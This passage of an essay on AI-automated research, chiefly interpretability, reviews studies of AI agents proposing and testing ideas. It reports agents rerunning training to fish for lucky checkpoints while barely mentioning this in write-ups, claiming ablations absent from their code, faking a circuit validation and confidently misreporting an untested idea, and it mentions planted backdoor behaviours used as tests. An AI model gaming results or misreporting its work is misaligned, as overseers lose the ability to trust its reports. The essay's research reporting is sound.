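| Random choice | 250.4 | not applicable |

The models' proposals clustered around sparse autoencoders and interpretability. When Artiles and colleagues had an automated system develop ten of Claude's ideas into research reports, the number centred on interpretability rose from two to eight. Such a model, if asked what interpretability should borrow next from another field, may well suggest something it has recently borrowed, such as sparse autoencoders.

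Some of this repetition is easy to fix. When Claude produced all 300 combinations in one request and could see its earlier answers, the number of distinct ideas more than tripled. However, 82% of the combinations still shared at least two of their three ideas with another combination.

Artiles and colleagues built an alternative from two small models. One learned which ideas plausibly belong in the same paper, and the other learned which combinations existing researchers were likely to think of. They searched for combinations that scored high on the first model and low on the second, which gave a diversity score of 225.2. Ten experts rated ten ideas per method, and the average quality was 4.03 for both these ideas and Claude's, compared with 3.75 for random combinations. Claude had written up every combination as a proposal, and a capable model may be able to make almost any combination sound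 reasonable. If so, such ratings are a poor guide to what works.

A test against real papers avoids that problem. Using only data from before 2025, Artiles and colleagues ranked all 1,143,135 combinations of three ideas by plausibility and kept the top 10,000. This list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers in 2025, about 36 times as many as chance would give. Of those 762, 29 had not appeared in any earlier paper in the collection, which is only 2.4 times as many as chance would give. Giving some weight to the second model raised the number of new combinations to 40, or 3.2 times chance, but reduced the total from 762 to 453.

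Predicting what a field will do next is thus much easier than predicting its new combinations. All the ideas came from research on language models, so even the new ones did not connect distant fields. Two of the researchers founded a company that sells tools for research discovery, and the comparison favours their method.

### Discoveries and errors together

Larger models have made discoveries despite failures like these. In 2026 AI contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and to a solution of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes fluid equations that breaks down in finite time. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions both and concludes that facts appearing only once in the training data make discovery possible.

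The idea comes from a statistical estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 in 100. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models in 2024. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, must then give substantial probability to statements that are not in its training data. Most such statements are false, so the model will make errors.

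Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries come from the same place, since a discovery is a true statement missing from the training data. They separate a small frontier of plausible candidates from a vast remainder of noise. If a share γ of the frontier statements a model produces are true, then

discoveries / errors on the frontier = γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 1/2 there is one error for every discovery, and with γ = 1/10 there are nine. Leaving out terms for chance variation, they also prove that

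α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(μ + c)

Here μ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, c is the calibration error, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are noise. The chance that a frontier candidate is true lies between α and β. With invented values of μ = 0.2, c = 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the probability lies between 0.9% and 11%. Since α and β are hard to estimate, the theory is more useful for predicting a direction than a number.

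To test that direction, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, with 12 and about 20 billion parameters, to name materials with given properties. They varied how many training examples had a chemical system (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) that appeared only once. They counted a discovery when a model named the exact formula of a material added to a database after the model's training data ended. Both models made more discoveries when more systems appeared only once. The same happened when the task was to find an edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity. As discoveries increased, errors on unseen materials from the same period as the training data also rose.

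Uzunoglu and colleagues found that discoveries increased with the share of training examples whose chemical system appeared only once, even when diversity was fixed, so their results don't prove that reading widely leads to discoveries. They defined diversity as the number of different chemical systems divided by the number of examples. Four examples from two systems have a diversity of 50%, whether they are split two and two, so that neither system appears once, or one and three, so that one does. The researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples from 5,000 systems, which kept diversity at 50%, and raised the share of examples whose system appeared only once from 0% to 40%.

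Diversity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't show that diversity is useless, because diversity was never varied on its own, and different sets of elements are a poor substitute for different fields.

A further experiment came closer to testing breadth. Models trained only on the DNA task did badly at finding materials, no matter how many of their DNA examples were unique. When the training also included materials, rare DNA examples generally helped, and the best mixture did slightly better than training on materials alone. In this experiment, training on a distant field helped only when the model was also trained on the field of the problem.

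If this carries over to models trained on nearly all the literature, broad training data matters partly because it includes obscure papers that state something no other paper does. Swanson's hypothesis depended on papers that specialists in the other field had no reason to read. But the ratio of discoveries to errors depends on γ, not μ, so more rare facts can produce more candidates without making each one more likely to be true. If one candidate in ten is right, a laboratory that can test five a year will make a discovery about once every two years, however many candidates the model produces.

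## Is finding the idea the slow step?

The argument's third premise is that finding a recombination is the slow step. Experimenters can now test this fairly directly by giving an idea to an automated researcher (an AI system that carries out research steps with little human help) and seeing how much work remains.

### Four steps

An import has four steps. Someone retrieves a concept from another field, sees that it fits the problem, adapts it, and validates the result. The history of sparse autoencoders gives a rough idea of how long these steps can take:

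| Step | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the concept and see that it fits | From Goh's suggestion that networks represent more features than they have neurons (2016) to the first dictionary learned on a transformer (2021) | 5 |
| Adapt it | From then to the first widely read SAEs for language models (2023) | 2 |
| Validate it | Still unfinished in late 2026 | 3 so far |

By this count, finding the idea took half the time, so the premise is at least plausible. Suppose a model had supplied the idea in 2016 and the other steps had taken just as long. Researchers would have needed five years instead of ten. In general, if finding the idea takes up a share p of the total time, making that step instant speeds up the whole process by a factor of

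1 / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5 the speed-up is twofold, and a tenfold speed-up would need p = 0.9. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Even twofold is a generous estimate, because researchers in 2016 also had less computing power. If researchers need another ten years to settle whether SAEs find the right features, p will fall to 0.25.

Mathematicians could check the disproof of the unit distance conjecture line by line, but interpretability researchers often have no agreed way to test an explanation of a neural network. Two different algorithms can pass the same causal test on one network, and partly random sparse autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones on the usual measures. Researchers can therefore finish every planned experiment and still not know whether their explanation is right.

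### Giving models the idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that came close to separating these steps. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training language models and compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

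On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Those results don't show which step failed, since the models had to do everything from scratch. The follow-up experiments are more informative. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of having memorised its details. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. The other, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, although the method was known to work. Fable 5 also failed to match the published result when Epoch AI gave it the full text of the paper.

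The models still failed to make the method work even when they had the idea. This is only one method from one paper, but it is the kind of evidence that counts most against the premise that finding the idea is the slow step.

In an earlier project, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a model generate research ideas by combining pairs of papers from a collection of more than 135. They asked original paper authors about the ideas' quality and feasibility, selected four, and had AI agents carry them out. Three of the four failed during implementation or evaluation.

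In one of these, the agent was supposed to combine a network that predicts how its surroundings will change with a method for searching through possible plans. Training was slow, and after 1% of the steps the agent replaced the central part of the design with a simpler standard method. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift". A failed run may therefore provide no evidence about the original idea, because the agent never tested it.

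The fourth idea did import an existing method, semantic entropy, which detects hallucinations by measuring how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The agents tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It didn't work well, and their paper explaining why was accepted at a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors. The result was useful, but none of the four recombinations had produced a working method. The project used models from 2025, so today's would probably get further.

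Trehan and Chopra also quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found models overconfident in existing methods. Papers seldom discuss why an obvious approach fails, so models see few such explanations in training. Even a model with perfect recall may therefore have learned what each method achieved but little about where people tried it and gave up. This would make it worse at judging whether a method suits a problem.

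### Good hypotheses, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that, unlike Epoch AI's task, had no number to improve. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished conference papers, gave the central question of each paper to an agent, and asked the researchers to review what it wrote. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access.

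The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but finding ideas was not the problem. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The persona paper's highest score was 3 out of 4, for originality. The agents also handled the engineering well, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

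The agents failed at testing their hypotheses. The one working on tables considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and stopped after five. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis and dropped it after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, so it ended up with its least interesting one.

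Criticism didn't help the agents much. A separate AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Both papers deserved rejection, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews therefore don't show that models can already judge research better than they can do it, which would let them learn from their own reviews.

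The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The study also required agents to produce a paper even if they had nothing to report. But a repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. That agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

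Neither this study nor Epoch AI's settles what the strongest models can do. Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's experiment.

### When there is a number to improve

Agents look much better on tasks where a computer can measure success within minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People contributed the deep ideas, such as Muon, a new weight-update method that cut training time by 21% in 2024. The contest credits AI systems with helping on four recent improvements.

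The essay also describes an AI system that rewrote a piece of code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold. Its version beat the best human versions by over 15%. The engineers who set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The AI's advantage here was in execution, the opposite of what we would expect from the recombination argument.

People who work with AI also get faster on such tasks. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

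AI agents perform unevenly even within AI development. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

A clear score can also lead models to cheat. Both models in Epoch AI's experiment repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Fable 5's reasoning described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research, which removes part of the time saved. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did not cheat in this way and reported negative results honestly, though unlike the models in Epoch AI's experiment, they had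 no single score to raise.

### Finding a feature

Interpretability has tasks of both kinds. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests one with clear scores. An agent receives a concept, such as "Portuguese", and has to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in an existing SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes its own test sentences and sees which latents they activate. The benchmark has 20 concepts and compares each choice with a latent that experts selected.

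It scores the choice in three ways:

- Rank measures how strongly the latent responds to the concept compared with all the others. If r is the average rank of the agent's latent and e that of the expert's, the score is 100 × 2e / (r + e). An agent's latent that ranks 30th on average, against 10th for the expert's, scores 50.
- Selectivity measures how well the latent separates texts that express the concept from similar texts that don't, such as an English text about Portugal. A score of 100 means perfect separation and 0 means no better than chance.
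- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when a researcher steers with the latent. The comparison is with no steering or with a random direction, whichever does better.

| Score | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Rank | 75.4 | 100 |
| Selectivity | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |

Different agents lead on different measures. Kimi K3 had the best overall score, and Grok 4.6 was best at steering.

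The agents often designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 read its results correctly when looking for "cat". It found a latent that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The latent responded to those too, so the agent concluded that it detected the letters c-a-t and rejected it. But when looking for "Portuguese", the agent wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

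The gap in steering may exaggerate the agents' weakness. Their tool showed only activations and ranks, so they apparently couldn't try steering with a latent before submitting it, whereas some of the expert choices came from public lists of latents already used for steering. The agents had to infer a causal effect from correlations, which earlier work on probes and SAEs had shown to be unreliable. A fairer test would let them steer during the search.

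The benchmark also doesn't test much of the work of borrowing an idea from another field. Someone else had chosen the method and trained the dictionary, so the agent only had to use them. The scores do show that agents can gather evidence about a network faster than they can interpret it.

### An agent brings in an algorithm from 2010

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes an experiment that tested nearly the whole argument. Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders and left it to work overnight.

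Chanin used artificial data with about 16,000 known features, so a program could check whether each latent was active when it should be. The F1 score combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The best existing SAE scored 0.88, and classifiers trained with the right answers scored 0.97. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. By morning its SAEs had reached 0.95, and within another day, with some suggestions from Chanin, they reached 0.97.

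Several changes contributed to this. Some came from Chanin or were already options in Chanin's code. But Claude found one of the most interesting by itself, in a 2010 paper on LISTA, a method for training a network to approximate sparse coding quickly. Chanin had told it to look at related fields but had never heard of LISTA. Claude turned the method into an encoder that makes a second, corrected guess:

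1. Compute the latents as an ordinary SAE does.
2. Rebuild the activation from them and subtract the result from the original, which leaves the part not yet explained.
3. Run that remainder through the encoder's matrix, and add 0.3 times the result to the first scores.
4. Apply the threshold again.

In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, features 1 and 2 were both present at strength 1, but the single-pass encoder gave each a strength of 0.5. The part left unexplained has a dot product of 0.25 with each of their directions. Adding 0.3 × 0.25 raises both strengths to 0.575, still short of the true value of 1, and leaves feature 3 off. The full correction, without the factor of 0.3, would have raised them to 0.75.

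Claude retrieved a concept, saw that it fitted and adapted it within about a day. That supports the second premise, though the recombination was less new than it seemed to Chanin. A commenter pointed out that SAE researchers already knew such algorithms in 2024 and had used a close relative of LISTA. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which brought matching pursuit to SAEs in 2025, also discusses LISTA's family of methods. Chanin thinks the idea would probably be obvious to an expert in both fields, but few people are experts in both, and Claude could fill that role.

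The project then stopped at validation. With the same correction of 0.3, the method seemed to break on SAEs for real language models. With smaller corrections, Chanin couldn't distinguish an improvement from noise. The available tests often give conflicting results, and evaluating one change properly can cost over $1,000. Claude had found and built the idea in hours, but it was still unproven when Chanin wrote about it.

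When Claude allowed more than three corrections, or let training adjust more of the encoder, the SAE explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Chanin could see this only because the true features were known. In a real language model they aren't, so the increase in explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

Another commenter had set Claude agents the same task and reached 0.989 with a different method, which removes latents that don't help the reconstruction. That score is higher than those of the classifiers trained with the right answers. The method could be a real advance or could just suit one artificial dataset, and the commenter hadn't tested it on a language model either. An agent that tries hundreds of variations on one benchmark will find some that work only on that benchmark. Chanin plans to use a varied set of artificial datasets, which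 should expose some of these, though artificial data may still differ from real activations in ways nobody has thought of.

Claude also rejected an idea it hadn't tested. Because of a bug, the new code had no effect, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work until Chanin asked it to check. Mistakes like this matter more when ideas are easy to generate, because nobody will recheck most of the hundreds that an agent discards.

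### Checking the claims

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan calls the field "a dream problem" for automated research. The experiments run entirely on computers, the tools already exist, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the network. He argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

Some of the failures he describes would be easy to miss in a written report. One agent claimed to have run ablations that were not in its code. Another was supposed to validate a circuit (a set of components thought to produce a behaviour), but it only checked whether the components were on the list it had been given.

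His group therefore built MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks a study's code as well as its text. It checks whether the experiments followed the plan and support the claims, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings generalise. For generalisation, it designs new situations and tests whether knowing the finding helps predict what will happen. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports on 30 studies, by both people and AI agents, that the group evaluated this way.

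A program can compare a claim with the code fairly objectively. Generalisation is harder to assess, because human reviewers disagree about whether the method, the finding about one model, or the broader concept should generalise. Tan also says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator. An automated reviewer can remove many bad studies and still be unable to tell which of the remaining explanations are right.

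### How soon?

Forecasts about automated interpretability differ mainly on how much of this checking machines can take over. A 2025 case study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, forecast that AI would automate the creation of new paradigms between 2027 and 2030 if progress can be verified automatically.

The best reply is that a new paradigm tends to change what counts as progress. In 2023, an automatic score for SAEs would have measured reconstruction error and sparsity. It could not have shown that translating activations into text was a promising alternative, because that method has no sparse dictionary to score. But some tests don't depend on the method. Developers can train a hidden behaviour into a model, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year, and see whether an investigator finds it. A completely new approach could score well on such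 tests. The forecast seems reasonable for progress that those tests can detect, but success at finding planted behaviours doesn't guarantee success at finding ones that arose naturally.

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim argues that automated research would compress decades of work into a much shorter time. If so, it doesn't matter much that the field would take decades at its present pace. Amdahl's law limits the speedup, since any step that agents can't accelerate takes as long as before, but the total time could still fall a lot. Suppose a programme would take people 30 years, and agents speed up everything except validation by a factor of 100. If validation is a tenth of the work, the programme takes about 3.3 years. If validation is three-tenths, as in the first ten years of the history of SAEs, it takes about 9.2 years.

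Validation should also speed up more in interpretability than in medicine, since it involves no patients and many experiments can run at once. It would then be limited by computing power and by how often people need to check agents' reports. Heimersheim's argument is strongest if both limits ease. It offers less reassurance about safety, because AI systems that could compress decades of interpretability research could probably do the same for research that makes AI more powerful.

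Others think theory has to come first. If researchers don't know what counts as a correct explanation of a network, faster experiments may only produce more explanations that pass inadequate tests. Chanin's extra corrections are a small example, since they improved the reconstruction but made the features worse. Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor also supports this view, because they had complete data and still didn't find the adders.

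But useful methods have often arrived before an agreed theory. For example, descriptions of activations helped Anthropic trace a model's unexpected use of Russian to faulty training data, even though they didn't settle what a feature is. A good theory also doesn't guarantee the right test. The Shapley value has had precise axioms since 1953, but researchers still disagree about what it means for an input to be absent.

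Theory may also be the part of interpretability that AI can speed up most, because theorems can be checked. A model strong in mathematics could produce results like the proof that simple SAE encoders must get some combinations of features wrong. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from a definition of "explanation", but it takes experiments and judgment to decide whether that definition picks out the explanations people need.
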